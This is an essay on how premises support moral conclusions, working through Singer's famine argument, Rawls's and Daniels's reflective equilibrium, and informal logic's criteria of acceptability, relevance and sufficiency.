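# Reflective equilibrium and the assessment of single moral arguments

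## What it is for premises to support a moral conclusion

A moral argument offers reasons for a conclusion about what someone ought to do, or about what is good, fair or owed. Teachers grade such arguments, ethics committees weigh them, and researchers now ask people and language models to score them. In each case, can a reader tell from the argument alone whether its premises are enough for its conclusion, or does the answer depend on everything else the reader believes?

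### Singer's famine argument

In November 1971 about nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medical care. The philosopher Peter Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more to relieve such suffering than they do, and that it is wrong of them not to. He did not number his steps. In a numbered list they come to roughly this:

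1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are very bad.
2. Anyone who can prevent something very bad, without sacrificing anything morally significant, ought to do so.
3. Affluent people spend considerable sums on things of no moral significance, such as new clothes bought to look well dressed.
4. Affluent people can prevent some of this suffering and death, and their means of doing so is to give those sums to famine relief.
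5. So affluent people ought to give those sums to famine relief.

Lines 1 to 4 are the premises and line 5 is the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* defines an argument as consisting of premises, a conclusion and an inference from the premises to the conclusion. Informal logic is the study of arguments as people make them in ordinary language. Its practitioners usually begin by writing an argument out as above, dropping digressions and supplying premises that the arguer left unstated. If the argument can be read in several ways, many practitioners choose the reading that makes it most credible.

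The argument relies most on premise 2. Singer illustrates it with a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in and pull the child out, since getting muddy clothes is insignificant compared with a child's death. He then insists that the principle applies regardless of distance or of how many other people could help and don't. He also has a stronger version, which excuses people from helping only if they would have to sacrifice something of *comparable* moral importance. That version seems to require people to give until giving more would cause them as much suffering as it would relieve. Singer thinks the stronger version is correct. He offers the moderate one, used in the list above, to show that even a principle he regards as undeniable would change how people live.

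### Validity and defeasible support

An argument is deductively valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The numbered form of Singer's argument is valid if we add the small assumption that someone who ought to bring something about ought to take their means of doing it. Singer similarly wrote that unless someone rejects the principle or finds a fault in the arguments, "the conclusion must stand, however strange it appears".

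However, anyone can make a weak argument valid by adding the premise "if all that is true, then so is the conclusion". Any doubt about the inference then becomes doubt about the new premise. Premise 2 is a far better premise than that, but we can still ask what supports it. Singer introduces the pond as an application of the principle, though many readers will also take it as a reason to believe the principle. It falls well short of proving the principle, because one case cannot entail a rule for all cases. A person could wade into the pond and hold, without contradiction, that duties to distant strangers are weaker.

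If the pond case supports premise 2 at all, it does so defeasibly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines reasoning as defeasible when it is rationally compelling but not deductively valid. The premises support the conclusion, but further information can defeat that support. Perception is the standard example. Pollock observes in *Defeasible Reasoning* that someone may believe a wall is grey because it looks grey. The belief can be justified even though looks can mislead.

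Most moral arguments outside philosophy journals have this looser form. A short argument similar to Singer's is that people are starving in Bengal and a relief fund is collecting for them, so you ought to give. Two kinds of consideration could defeat it. You might remember that you have promised the money to someone else who needs it. That is a reason to think the conclusion false, which philosophers call a rebutting defeater. Or you might learn that the fund's lorries cannot reach the refugees. That is an undercutting defeater, because it breaks the usual connection between a collection for the starving and a duty to contribute, without giving you a reason to think that you ought to keep your money. In 1930 the philosopher David Ross based his account of duty on defeasible support. On his account, a promise creates a *prima facie* obligation, a good but defeasible ground for thinking that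 one ought, all things considered, to keep it.

If a conclusion follows validly from a set of premises, it also follows from every larger set that contains them, so nothing a reader learns later can undo the inference. Defeasible support, by contrast, can be lost when a premise is added.

The news about the lorries undercuts the step from premises to conclusion in the short version of the famine argument. In the numbered version, it leaves that step intact but shows that premise 4 is false. A grader who marks the truth of the premises separately from their support for the conclusion would take marks off in different places, even though the fact and the dispute are the same. How much an argument's premises support its conclusion therefore depends partly on how someone has chosen to write it out.

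A more radical possibility is that support depends on what the reasoner already believes. David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors, whose work the encyclopedia's entry describes, showed how to define defeasible support in terms of changes of belief. A conclusion *B* follows defeasibly from a premise *A*, relative to a set of beliefs *T*, if adding *A* to *T* and adjusting would leave one believing *B*. On this definition, each starting set of beliefs has its own relation of support, so the question "do these premises support this conclusion?" is incomplete until someone says whose beliefs are in the background. Other logicians define defeasible support without mentioning anyone's beliefs, for instance as truth of the conclusion in the most normal situations in which the premises hold.

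### Local and global sufficiency

People who study argument quality call enough support *sufficiency*, and they distinguish two kinds. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) draws on earlier theories of what makes an argument good and gives the most widely used definitions. Premises have local sufficiency if, together, they "give enough support to make it rational to draw" the conclusion. Argumentation has global sufficiency if it "adequately rebuts those counter-arguments to it that can be anticipated". *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 103 datasets of graded arguments and found that the 2017 scheme was still the most commonly adopted.

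"Global" sufficiency here is a matter of answering objections, not of fitting with someone's whole moral outlook. Singer's numbered argument has little or no global sufficiency, since it answers no objections. His full paper has a good deal, because he replies to people who say that he revises ordinary morality too drastically, that aid is the government's job, and that without population control relief only postpones starvation. Whether he has replied to *enough* objections is a further problem. There may be no limit to their number, so the definition includes only those that an arguer can anticipate.

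*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) gives a plain-language version of the definition of local sufficiency, in which the reader assumes that the reasons are true and then asks whether any other reason is necessary to reach the conclusion. This assumption separates sufficiency from the question of whether anyone should believe the premises. It also has the odd result that Singer's numbered argument is fully sufficient, because its conclusion follows if premises 1 to 4 are true. A critic who thinks the conclusion absurd must dispute the premises, most likely premise 2.

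In practice, graders often give the two kinds of sufficiency the same mark. Wachsmuth and colleagues had three experts grade texts from online debate sites on a scale from 1 to 3. Of the 304 texts that all three regarded as arguments, 13 got the top mark for local sufficiency by majority score, and only one got it for global sufficiency, as very few included any rebuttal. Ivanova and Gubelmann (2025), in *The Shift from Logic to Dialectic in Argumentation Theory*, re-examined the individual marks and found that each expert had given a text the same mark for both kinds in about 70 to 82 per cent of cases. They suspect that the graders, having no stated opponent or audience, imagined their own. That may well be so, but the lowest mark was the most common on both scales, so a fair amount of overlap would have occurred anyway.

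Ivanova and Gubelmann also point out that whether premises are sufficient depends on the audience, unlike whether an inference is deductively valid. A sticker marked "organic" is reason enough for a trusting shopper to think that an orange was grown organically, but not for someone who believes that the food industry always lies. Yet they recommend judging isolated arguments for relevance and sufficiency, as matters of logic, and leaving only the acceptability of premises to the study of debate. These two positions seem incompatible, because an isolated argument has no definite degree of sufficiency if sufficiency varies with the audience.

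Singer faced a version of this difficulty. In a later postscript he conceded to the philosopher John Arthur that the phrase "morally significant" needs more explanation, and that explaining it would take "nothing less than a full-fledged ethical theory". He had hoped to avoid supplying one by letting readers apply, within limits, their own idea of what is significant. This works for readers who already agree that being fashionably dressed is not morally significant, but he granted that someone could think it is without being obviously irrational. Such a person can agree that line 5 follows from lines 1 to 4 but reject premise 3, and so find little reason in the argument to give anything away. A reader's other beliefs therefore plainly affect which premises that reader accepts. It is less obvious whether they also affect how strongly the premises, once accepted, support the conclusion, and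 much of the disagreement about single moral arguments depends on the answer.

### The regress of reasons

Suppose a reader accepts the inference but asks why anyone should believe premise 2. Singer can point to the pond, or to the principle that morality is impartial between persons. The reader can then ask what supports those. If every reason needs a further reason, the chain has no end, and it seems that nothing in it is ever justified. Philosophers call this the regress problem. Singer deals with it in the case of premise 1 by declining to argue that death by starvation is bad. He tells his readers, "Those who disagree need read no further."

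Foundationalists say that the chain of justification ends in basic beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes these as beliefs whose justification doesn't depend on any other belief, and on which all other justified beliefs ultimately rest. A foundationalist about ethics might treat as basic the judgment that one ought to save the drowning child, or that starvation is bad, and hold that Singer's principle has to be justified by its connection with such judgments. Basic beliefs need not be infallible, and modest foundationalists allow that a person may later revise them. In ethics, it is hard to say which beliefs are basic, since people can be equally confident of incompatible ones.

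Coherentists hold that beliefs can support one another instead of forming a chain. On their view, a belief is justified by its place in a system whose members fit together logically, explain one another and make one another more probable. Singer's principle would then gain support from explaining why one should save the child, and the judgment about the child would gain support from falling under a principle that also makes sense of other cases. Both would also have to fit with the person's other beliefs, for instance about impartiality or what parents owe their own children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* records the standard worry that a set of beliefs may fit together well and still be fiction.

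Infinitists such as Peter Klein offer a third, less popular response. They accept that the chain of reasons never ends and deny that this is a defect. Turri disputes Klein's case for the view in *On the Regress Argument for Infinitism*. None of these theories settles by itself how to grade a written argument. A coherentist can agree that line 5 follows from lines 1 to 4, and a foundationalist can hold that a single argument rarely contains everything that bears on its conclusion.

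### Why moral conclusions are a hard case

A sceptical shopper can have a laboratory test the orange for pesticides, and anyone who tested enough oranges would learn how far to trust the stickers. So people can check, at least over many cases, whether the evidence they counted as enough really was enough.

No agreed test of this kind exists for "affluent people ought to give those sums to famine relief". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ethical judgments among the claims that are not easily classed as true or false, which is one reason informal logicians ask whether premises are acceptable instead of whether they are true. Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, would say that the conclusion is true or false. They may be right, but a grader still has nowhere to look up which it is. Singer would also reject common opinion as a test, because he holds that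 the way people do in fact judge has no bearing on whether his conclusion is correct. Romberg and colleagues write that there is "no unequivocal ground truth" for the quality of arguments in general either. So when two careful readers disagree about whether Singer's premises are enough to support his conclusion, neither can point to an independently established answer to show that the other has misjudged.

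Philosophers have taken three main positions on how to judge whether premises support a moral conclusion. John Rawls and Norman Daniels held that a moral view is justified by how its principles, judgments about cases and background theories fit together, a state they called reflective equilibrium. On their view, a single argument has its force as part of that whole. Informal logicians in the tradition of Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair assess each argument separately by asking whether its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient. Others deny that any general standard of sufficiency fits moral argument.

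## The holist view of Rawls and Daniels

Rawls and Daniels were holists about justification. They held that a person who wants to defend one moral belief must in the end defend the whole set of beliefs it belongs to. Holism about reasons is a different view, which says that a feature that favours an act in one case may not favour it in another. Someone can accept either view without the other.

### Goodman on rules and inferences

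To justify a deduction, people show that it follows the rules of deductive inference. Philosophers have traditionally justified the rules themselves by deriving them from a self-evident axiom or by grounding them in the nature of the human mind. Nelson Goodman (1955), in *The New Riddle of Induction*, argued instead that the rules are justified by their agreement with the inferences people actually make and accept. "A rule is amended if it yields an inference we are unwilling to accept", he wrote, and people reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend.

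A gambler who bets on red because black has come up six times running makes an inference that many people find natural. She may give it up when she sees that it conflicts with the rule that one spin of a fair wheel doesn't affect the next. She keeps the rule because it accounts for many other inferences that she trusts. Goodman granted that justifying rules and inferences by each other looks circular, but he called the circle virtuous.

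His account changes little about the everyday assessment of single inferences. A logician can check a deduction against the rules and call it valid without asking what justifies them. The wider practice matters only when someone questions a rule. Ethics has few principles with the standing of the rules of logic, so someone who cites a principle to defend a moral argument will probably soon have to defend the principle too.

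Rawls cited Goodman's discussion as a parallel to his own, but he probably didn't take the idea from it. Schmidt (2024), in *Defining the method of reflective equilibrium*, traces Rawls's version to a 1950 dissertation and a 1951 paper, and suggests that several philosophers reached the same idea independently around that time.

### Considered judgments and fixed points

In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) looked for principles of justice to govern a society's main institutions. He imagined people choosing these principles without knowing, for example, whether they were rich or poor, so that nobody could tailor the principles to their own advantage. He called this imaginary situation the original position.

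For Rawls, it wasn't enough that such people would choose a principle. The principles also had to match the judgments about justice we are most confident in, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He called these convictions "provisional fixed points". We are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and he hoped the principles would guide us there.

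When the principles and the judgments conflict, we can change either the description of the original position or the judgments, since even the judgments we treat as fixed points are open to revision. Rawls assumed that by going back and forth we would eventually bring principles and judgments into agreement, a state he called reflective equilibrium. It is an equilibrium because the principles and judgments agree, and it is reflective because we know which principles our judgments conform to and what those principles rest on. A new case or argument can upset this equilibrium.

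Only considered judgments enter the process. For Rawls, these are judgments made in conditions favourable to judging well. The person knows the relevant facts, is calm, wants to reach the right answer and doesn't stand to gain from a particular answer. Rawls also set aside hesitant judgments. A considered judgment can be about a case ("what he did was wrong because it hurt her") or about a general matter ("one ought to keep one's promises"). Both examples come from *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course.

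Even some supporters of the method criticize the filter. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* suggests that people may recognize gross wrongdoing better when they are outraged than when they are calm. Ignoring the judgments of people who stand to gain also counts against ethical egoism, the view that people ought to do what is best for themselves, before anyone has argued about it. Knight's entry on the method in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality. If he discards his uncertain judgments, he loses the ones most likely to correct the others.

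The handout's remedy is to include every judgment and to treat the reasons for filtering as further beliefs, which a person can revise like any others. This seems the better course for a holist, who has no obvious reason to exempt from revision the belief that people judge badly when they are upset.

Near the end of the book, Rawls defended his approach by comparing it with two others. Some philosophers look for self-evident first principles and deduce the rest of morality from them. He replied that no set of first principles can plausibly be considered necessary and therefore able to justify all the rest. Others define moral terms in non-moral ones and then establish moral conclusions by common sense and science. Rawls said that these conclusions depend mostly on the definitions, which need a justification of their own. He proposed that we treat a moral theory like any other theory and judge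 it by how well the whole of it fits and organises our considered judgments. Justification then comes from "the mutual support of many considerations", which together form a single coherent view.

This is a strong argument because it doesn't require anyone to give up a principle that seems self-evident. People can begin with all the confidence they have in the principle, and they may well end up keeping it. They just can't treat it as settled before they have weighed it against their other judgments and principles. Knight's entry quotes the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who described the method as "a level playing field of intuitive justification" for judgments and principles of every degree of generality.

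### Revising a principle, then a judgment

Suppose that a member of a hospital ethics committee wants to know whether age may count in deciding who gets scarce treatment. She starts with three judgments:

- It is wrong to refuse someone a transplant because of their race.
- It is wrong to refuse someone a transplant because of their age.
- It is fair for a public health service to give children free dental care and to charge adults for it.

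She also feels that her father, who is 81 and needs a kidney, should be near the top of the waiting list. She sets that judgment aside because she has a stake in it.

To account for the first two judgments, she proposes the principle that health services should never treat patients differently because of a trait they did not choose. But nobody chooses their age, so the principle implies that free dental care for children is unfair. She is sure that it is fair, so she revises the principle.

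To do that, she asks why the scheme seems fair. She answers that the adults who now pay had free care as children. This suggests a new principle: health services should not treat patients differently because of an unchosen trait if doing so entitles some people to less than others over their whole lives. This principle permits the dental scheme but still forbids racial discrimination, since people don't belong to each race in turn.

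The new principle conflicts with her second judgment. If a health service stops offering transplants at 75 and applies the rule to everyone throughout their lives, nobody is entitled to less than anyone else over a lifetime. She could look for yet another principle. But when she examines her judgment about age, she finds she had simply classed age with race as a trait that ought not to matter, and she now sees a difference between them. She therefore replaces the judgment with a narrower one, that it is wrong to impose an age limit suddenly on people who are already old. They would lose transplants without having had the better-funded care that the limit is meant to provide for younger patients.

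Daniels himself compared rationing by age with rationing by race in his earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He wrote that many people at first think the two are equally bad, but may come to think that rationing by age is acceptable under some conditions. He called this a moral surprise.

The committee member didn't have to make either revision. She could have explained the dental scheme by saying that children can't earn the money to pay a dentist. She would then have revised her principle to make an exception for people who can't pay, and kept her original judgment about transplants. Rawls allowed that the judgments we start from and the course of our reflection may both affect where we end up, and he left open whether there is a single equilibrium.

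### Narrow and wide equilibrium

The committee member has so far reached only a narrow reflective equilibrium. She has fitted a principle to her initial judgments and resolved a conflict. Her colleagues could fit different principles to different judgments just as well. As Daniels pointed out in his encyclopedia entry, one person's narrow equilibrium might be utilitarian and another's libertarian, and the narrow method gives nobody a reason to prefer either.

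He compared narrow equilibrium with grammar. A linguist who finds the rules behind a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical has finished the job, because nobody asks whether the speaker ought to have those rules. In ethics, people also ask whether someone ought to hold the principles behind their moral judgments.

To reach a wide equilibrium, a person has to consider all the principles to which she might plausibly conform her judgments, "together with all relevant philosophical arguments for them". This may greatly change her sense of justice. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach a wide equilibrium, since nobody can examine every possible principle and argument. He settled for comparing his theory with a few well-known rivals, above all utilitarianism, and claimed only that this brought him closer to the ideal.

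The committee member would also have to consider the utilitarian proposal that hospitals should give treatment to whoever will get the most healthy life from it. Like her principle, that proposal often favours younger patients, but it also gives people with life-shortening disabilities lower priority at every age. If she finds that unacceptable, she has a new reason to prefer her own principle.

### Daniels's three sets of beliefs

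In *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, first published in 1979, Daniels (1996) argued that philosophers had pictured moral theories too simply, as sets of judgments and the principles that account for them. When judgments and principles conflict, or when different people's theories conflict, philosophers are tempted to privilege either the judgments, by calling them intuitions, or the principles, by calling them self-evident. Daniels found neither option attractive. He also thought that consistency between judgments and principles was not enough, because the judgments may reflect only a person's class, culture or self-interest.

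He therefore added a third set of beliefs. A person in wide reflective equilibrium has made the following three sets cohere:

- (a) her considered moral judgments
- (b) her moral principles
- (c) the background theories that bear on which principles to accept, for instance theories of the person, of society or of the role of morality.

A theory of personal identity could count heavily for or against the committee member's principle about transplants, even though the theory has nothing to do with hospitals. Her principle assumes that free dental care at the age of 10 can help to make up for a refused transplant at 80. This is plausible if she thinks of the girl and the old woman as one person, whose gains and losses belong to a single life. It is much less plausible if she thinks that survival is a matter of degree and that few psychological ties remain after seventy years, because the old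 woman is then refused the transplant largely for someone else's benefit.

Daniels's version has become the standard account of wide reflective equilibrium, but it may not be what Rawls had in mind. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* points out that Rawls argued in a 1974 lecture that moral theory is largely independent of the theory of meaning, the theory of knowledge and the problem of personal identity. Rawls also never said explicitly that people may revise their non-moral theories while reaching a moral equilibrium. For him, the equilibrium was wide because it took account of rival moral conceptions and the arguments for them.

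Daniels's third set, (c), is also very hard to limit, because theories that bear on the background theories are relevant too, and so are theories that bear on those, until the set includes most of philosophy. This makes the method harder to carry out. It also makes the standing of any one argument harder to settle, because there is no obvious limit to the beliefs that could affect it.

### The independence constraint

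Daniels saw that a person could add background theories without adding any support. Suppose the committee member adopts the theory that fairness concerns whole lives rather than single moments, and her only reason is that it fits her judgment about children's dental care. That judgment already supported her principle, so if she also cites the theory in the principle's favour, she counts the judgment twice.

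Suppose instead that she believes the theory because she thinks it right to hold a man of fifty to a promise he made at thirty, and fair to pay people in old age a pension they earned when young. She would hold these judgments even if she had never thought about health care. The theory then gives her principle support from judgments that are not about health care.

Daniels's independence constraint requires support of this second sort. He wrote that "there seems to be no gain" from background theories that lack it, beyond the support that a narrow equilibrium would already give the principles. His case for wide equilibrium therefore depends on the constraint. Without it, a person could build an elaborate system of principles and theories resting entirely on the few judgments she started with, and the system would look far better supported than it was.

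Daniels required only partial independence between the judgments that constrain the principles and those that constrain the background theories. In the wording that *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* quotes, "some interesting, nontrivial portions" of the two sets must be disjoint. Knight's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states a stricter rule, under which no judgment may belong to both sets. Daniels's wording seems preferable, because a theory that shares some of its supporting judgments with a principle but has others of its own still adds some support, though less than a fully independent theory would.

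According to the handout, it is also unclear what "constrains" means. If a person's principles have to account for all of her considered judgments, then every judgment constrains the principles, and none is left to support the background theories separately. This is a serious problem for a complete moral theory such as utilitarianism, which is supposed to cover every case, but less serious for a principle about health care, which doesn't have to account for judgments about promises.

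Daniels also wanted the constraint because a moral principle may fit a set of judgments by accident, just as every coin in someone's pocket may be silver without any law requiring it. Scientists tell laws from accidental generalisations partly by checking whether they cohere with neighbouring theories, and Daniels wanted to use background theories to test principles in the same way.

Michael DePaul, another defender of reflective equilibrium, thought the constraint unnecessary. In his view, anyone who made up background theories to suit her moral judgments wouldn't be following the method, and testing a principle against enough cases would show whether it fitted by accident. More cases do help, but if the committee member has an unnoticed bias in favour of the young, it will probably also affect her judgments about further hospital cases, and her principle will still fit them. Judgments about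 promises and pensions are less likely to contain the same mistake.

Schmidt regards the constraint as an optional addition to the method, because Daniels would have had to defend it using a version of reflective equilibrium that did not already include it. That is a fair point about how to define the method, but it doesn't affect Daniels's point about support. Counting a judgment twice adds no support, whether or not the constraint is part of the method's definition.

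### What a single argument does

Daniels described the philosophical arguments for and against principles as "inferences from relevant background theories". On this view, an argument carries support from one part of a person's beliefs to another. The committee member might argue that an age limit which applies to everyone is fair because a person's life is a single whole, people are owed fair shares over whole lives, and such a limit gives them fair shares. The argument is useful to her because it connects her view about transplants to beliefs she holds on other grounds. How much support it carries depends on how well supported those beliefs are, which she can't learn from the argument itself.

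Rawls drew a related distinction between proof and justification. A proof, he said, only displays logical relations between propositions. Justification is "argument addressed to those who disagree with us", or to ourselves when we are undecided, and it has to start from something both sides accept. Ideally, we justify a conception of justice to someone by proving its principles from premises we share, and those principles also have consequences that match our considered judgments. A proof can become a justification if the other person already accepts its premises, or finds its conclusions so comprehensive and compelling that they come to accept the premises.

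Singer's famine argument is a proof in this sense, and for a reader who accepts all four premises it may also be a justification. But a reader who finds the conclusion far less compelling than the premises can reject it and infer that a premise is false. The proof shows only that she can't keep all the premises and reject the conclusion. To decide whether to give up a premise or accept the conclusion, she has to consider what else she believes.

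The logical relation between premises and conclusion, at least, doesn't seem to depend on what else a person believes. *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* asks whether a person has to revise her beliefs whenever they conflict, or only when she believes that they do. If only the second, she could reach equilibrium by being too lazy or too bad at logic to notice any conflict. Requiring her to believe that there is a conflict also starts a regress. Suppose she accepts a principle, a judgment, and the claim that the two are inconsistent. These three beliefs oblige her to revise something only because they really are inconsistent together. If that fact is enough without her believing it, then the conflict between the principle and the judgment should have been enough at the start. So even a holist has reason to accept that some facts about how premises bear on a conclusion hold whatever anyone thinks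 of them. Goodman would add that people may still revise the rules of logic they use to recognise such facts.

Rawls was also cautious about arguments by counterexample, which are among the most common single arguments in ethics. A critic describes a case in which a theory gives the wrong answer and concludes that the theory is false. Rawls replied that all moral theories are presumably mistaken somewhere, so we may learn nothing new from a counterexample. He thought it more important to find out how often and how far a theory goes wrong, and whether any rival is better overall. On this view, a good argument against a theory may still give us little reason to abandon it.

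Rawls applied the same standard to his own theory. He compared his principles with a short list of alternatives, and he doubted that they would come out best on anything like a complete list. He thought he had shown, at most, that a finally adequate theory would look more like his own than like the others he discussed.

### Stronger and weaker holism

Other philosophers have stated holism in forms that differ in how much they leave for a judge of one argument to do.

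Catherine Elgin has worked out the fullest theory of this kind. Baumberger and Brun describe her project as an epistemology, a general theory of knowledge and justification, based on reflective equilibrium. In *Considered Judgment* (1996), Elgin held that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of thought, and that a single claim is justified by belonging to a justified system. Taken strictly, this means no argument justifies its conclusion by itself. An evaluator can say that the premises support the conclusion within a given system, but whether anyone should believe the conclusion depends on how good the system is.

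Elgin softened this view by giving people's existing commitments a little credibility of their own. She pointed out that people act on their convictions and tend to lose confidence in those that keep leading them astray, so a conviction that survives has something in its favour. She required such commitments to "underwrite coherence", since a system may be coherent only because its author ignored whatever didn't fit. An argument from premises that someone already holds can therefore create a weak presumption in favour of its conclusion before anyone has examined the whole system. An evaluator could reasonably record that presumption, as long as nobody treats it as a final verdict.

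Ronald Dworkin went further in one respect, arguing in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that only moral claims, together with relevant facts, can support a moral claim. Each supporting claim needs support from others in turn, and morality has no axioms at which the process could stop. A complete defence of a conviction would have to bring in one value after another until it came back to where it began, which nobody manages in practice.

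It follows that no written moral argument, including Singer's numbered list, is sufficient if "sufficient" means that nothing more needs to be said for the conclusion. Dworkin still thought that moral claims can be true and that some arguments for them are better than others. In his view, a true moral claim is true because of the case that people can make for it, and a single argument gives part of that case. An evaluator can ask whether that part is sound as far as it goes, and whether the arguer would stand by the same values in other situations.

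Schmidt gives the mildest version of this view in a paper from a *Synthese* collection that its editors introduced in 2025. He tries to define reflective equilibrium by the fewest possible rules, and arrives at four. People must start from beliefs they actually hold, though they may add hypotheses they think worth considering. They must treat every belief as open to revision. They must follow what he calls moderate holism. And they must choose the system of beliefs that is most plausible as a whole, given how its parts bear on one another and how strongly they hold each belief.

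Moderate holism has two parts. First, a person must consider all the beliefs and theories that she would think relevant after due reflection, though she may stop short of this ideal when she lacks the time. A belief is relevant only if including it would foreseeably change the main result. Second, she must weigh conflicting beliefs as parts of whole systems and not "in isolation". The committee member, for instance, should compare the system she would have if she kept her judgment about transplants with the one she would have if she kept the conflicting principle, rather than ask whether the judgment seems stronger than the principle.

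Schmidt's rules separate working out how an argument's premises bear on its conclusion from deciding whether to accept that conclusion. A person must do the first before she can compare systems, and the rules don't prevent her from doing it one argument at a time. She can do the second only after the comparison. Schmidt therefore treats the back-and-forth that Rawls described as a series of trial adjustments, which commit nobody until all the relevant beliefs have been included. But he counts a belief as relevant only if it would change the result, so an evaluator doesn't need to know everything the arguer thinks. If the argument is about transplants, she can leave out the arguer's views on astronomy, and probably most of their views on ethics.

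## The view that arguments can be judged one at a time

Schmidt thinks that working out how one argument's premises bear on its conclusion is only a step towards comparing whole systems of belief. But informal logicians think that a reader who examines a single argument carefully can often tell whether it is any good, and sometimes gains a reason to believe its conclusion.

### From soundness to acceptability, relevance and sufficiency

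The methods of informal logic come from the classroom. In the 1960s, North American students wanted courses that dealt with current issues, above all the Vietnam War, but the leading logic textbooks offered formal methods and invented examples. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ralph Johnson and Anthony Blair, at the University of Windsor in Ontario, championed informal logic as a field of its own. Their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* came out in 1977.

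Hitchcock (2014) explains in *Groundwork in the Theory of Argumentation*, a review of Blair's collected papers, that Johnson and Blair began with bad arguments and sorted fallacies by the arguer's mistake: relying on a problematic premise, giving an irrelevant reason, or jumping to a hasty conclusion. Their criteria for a good argument are the opposites of these mistakes. The premises must be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient for it.

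The older standard was soundness, which requires true premises and a valid inference. It is the wrong test because it rules out some good reasoning. Freeman, in *The Place of Informal Logic in Philosophy* (2000), imagines a jury that convicts a man of terrorism. Ten eyewitnesses identify him as the person who parked a van outside a public building, and forensic evidence shows that explosives in the van then blew up and killed many people. The evidence doesn't entail his guilt, so the jurors' reasoning isn't sound, but they are plainly justified in convicting him.

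Soundness is also too permissive a standard for judging arguments. Hoffmann and Catrambone (2023), in *Bad Arguments and Objectively Bad Arguments*, borrow the example "Both Pierre and Marie Curie were physicists. Therefore, Marie Curie was a physicist." The argument is sound, but it is no use to anyone who doubts the conclusion.

A grader who must decide whether Singer's premise 2 is true has to settle a large question in ethics before she can mark the essay. Under the acceptability criterion, she only has to decide whether the premise is reasonable to accept. Some logicians think this criterion is too weak. Allen (2013), in *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy*, argues that a theory could require true premises for an argument to be good, and could also require that an audience be justified in accepting them for the argument to be good relative to that audience. Johnson himself later required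 both truth and acceptability, according to the notes on his work in McMaster University's *Ralph Johnson*. Acceptability alone seems easier to apply to moral arguments, since two graders may agree that a principle is reasonable to accept while disagreeing about whether it is true.

The Canadian philosopher Trudy Govier adapted the criteria for her textbook as acceptability, relevance and good grounds. In *Arguing Forever?* (Govier, 1997) she calls an argument cogent if it meets all three. She concludes that one person can have a cogent argument for a claim while someone else has a cogent argument against it, because acceptable premises may be false and good grounds may fall short of entailment. Judging Singer's argument cogent would therefore leave open whether affluent people ought to give.

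### Marking the famine argument

Suppose a student hands in Singer's argument in its numbered form. The grader starts with acceptability and takes the premises one by one. Hitchcock reports some general standards that Govier proposed, under which a premise is acceptable if people can know it a priori, if it is common knowledge, or if it can serve provisionally because nobody knows it to be unacceptable. Line 1, that suffering and death from hunger are very bad, is about as close to common knowledge as a moral claim gets. Line 4, that affluent people's money can relieve some of this suffering, is a factual claim that the grader can assess by looking at what relief agencies have achieved. Line 3, about spending on things of no moral significance, is partly an observation and partly a moral judgment.

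Line 2, Singer's principle about preventing very bad things, isn't common knowledge, but it might serve provisionally. Whether that is enough depends on where the argument appears, as Blair argued in a 1995 paper that Hitchcock summarises. In a quarrel between two people, a premise needs support only if the other person challenges it. In a scholarly journal, it needs support if a referee or someone in the accessible literature has challenged it. A philosopher who repeated Singer's argument in a journal today would have to defend the phrase "morally significant", because Arthur has challenged it in print, though a student in a first-year seminar might not have to.

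Relevance is hard to define. Blair proposed that a premise is relevant if it belongs to a set of premises that warrants the conclusion. Hitchcock shows that this definition makes almost any premise relevant. If the student adds a line about new clothes coming in many colours, the enlarged set still warrants the conclusion, so the new line counts as relevant. His remedy is to treat a premise as irrelevant if the others still warrant the conclusion without it. This test excludes the line about colours but keeps line 3, because without line 3 nothing shows that affluent people could give the money without sacrificing something that matters.

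Blair's definition also wrongly implies that no premise of an insufficient argument is relevant. In the short version of the famine argument (people are starving, a fund is collecting for them, so you ought to give), the starvation is obviously relevant even if the argument needs more premises. Hitchcock therefore counts a premise as relevant if it could justify the conclusion together with added premises that would not be enough on their own.

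The last criterion, sufficiency, is easy for the grader to judge in the numbered version, since the conclusion follows from lines 1 to 4. For the short version she needs a test that doesn't demand validity. In *Christian Kock's Attack on Sufficiency*, an essay defending the criterion, Blair counts support as sufficient if, granted the premises, it would be unreasonable to reject the conclusion or to insist on more evidence first. He accepts that the concept is vague, but some cases are clearly sufficient and others clearly insufficient. For example, he considers skin colour and country of birth plainly insufficient grounds for judging people's characters. He includes moral arguments about obligations among those that can have sufficient support without entailing their conclusions.

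A grader could reasonably say that the short famine argument is not one of them, because it leaves out whether the fund can reach the refugees and what the giver would have to go without. She can notice both gaps without a moral theory.

Hoffmann and Catrambone turn this kind of observation into a method. An argument's conclusion determines some of the points its premises have to cover. Their example is the economist Nicholas Stern's claim that the benefits of strong, early action on climate change far outweigh the economic costs of not acting. To support it, he has to address the net benefits of acting and those of doing nothing. If he had left out either, anyone who understood the conclusion could have seen that the argument was incomplete, whatever their values.

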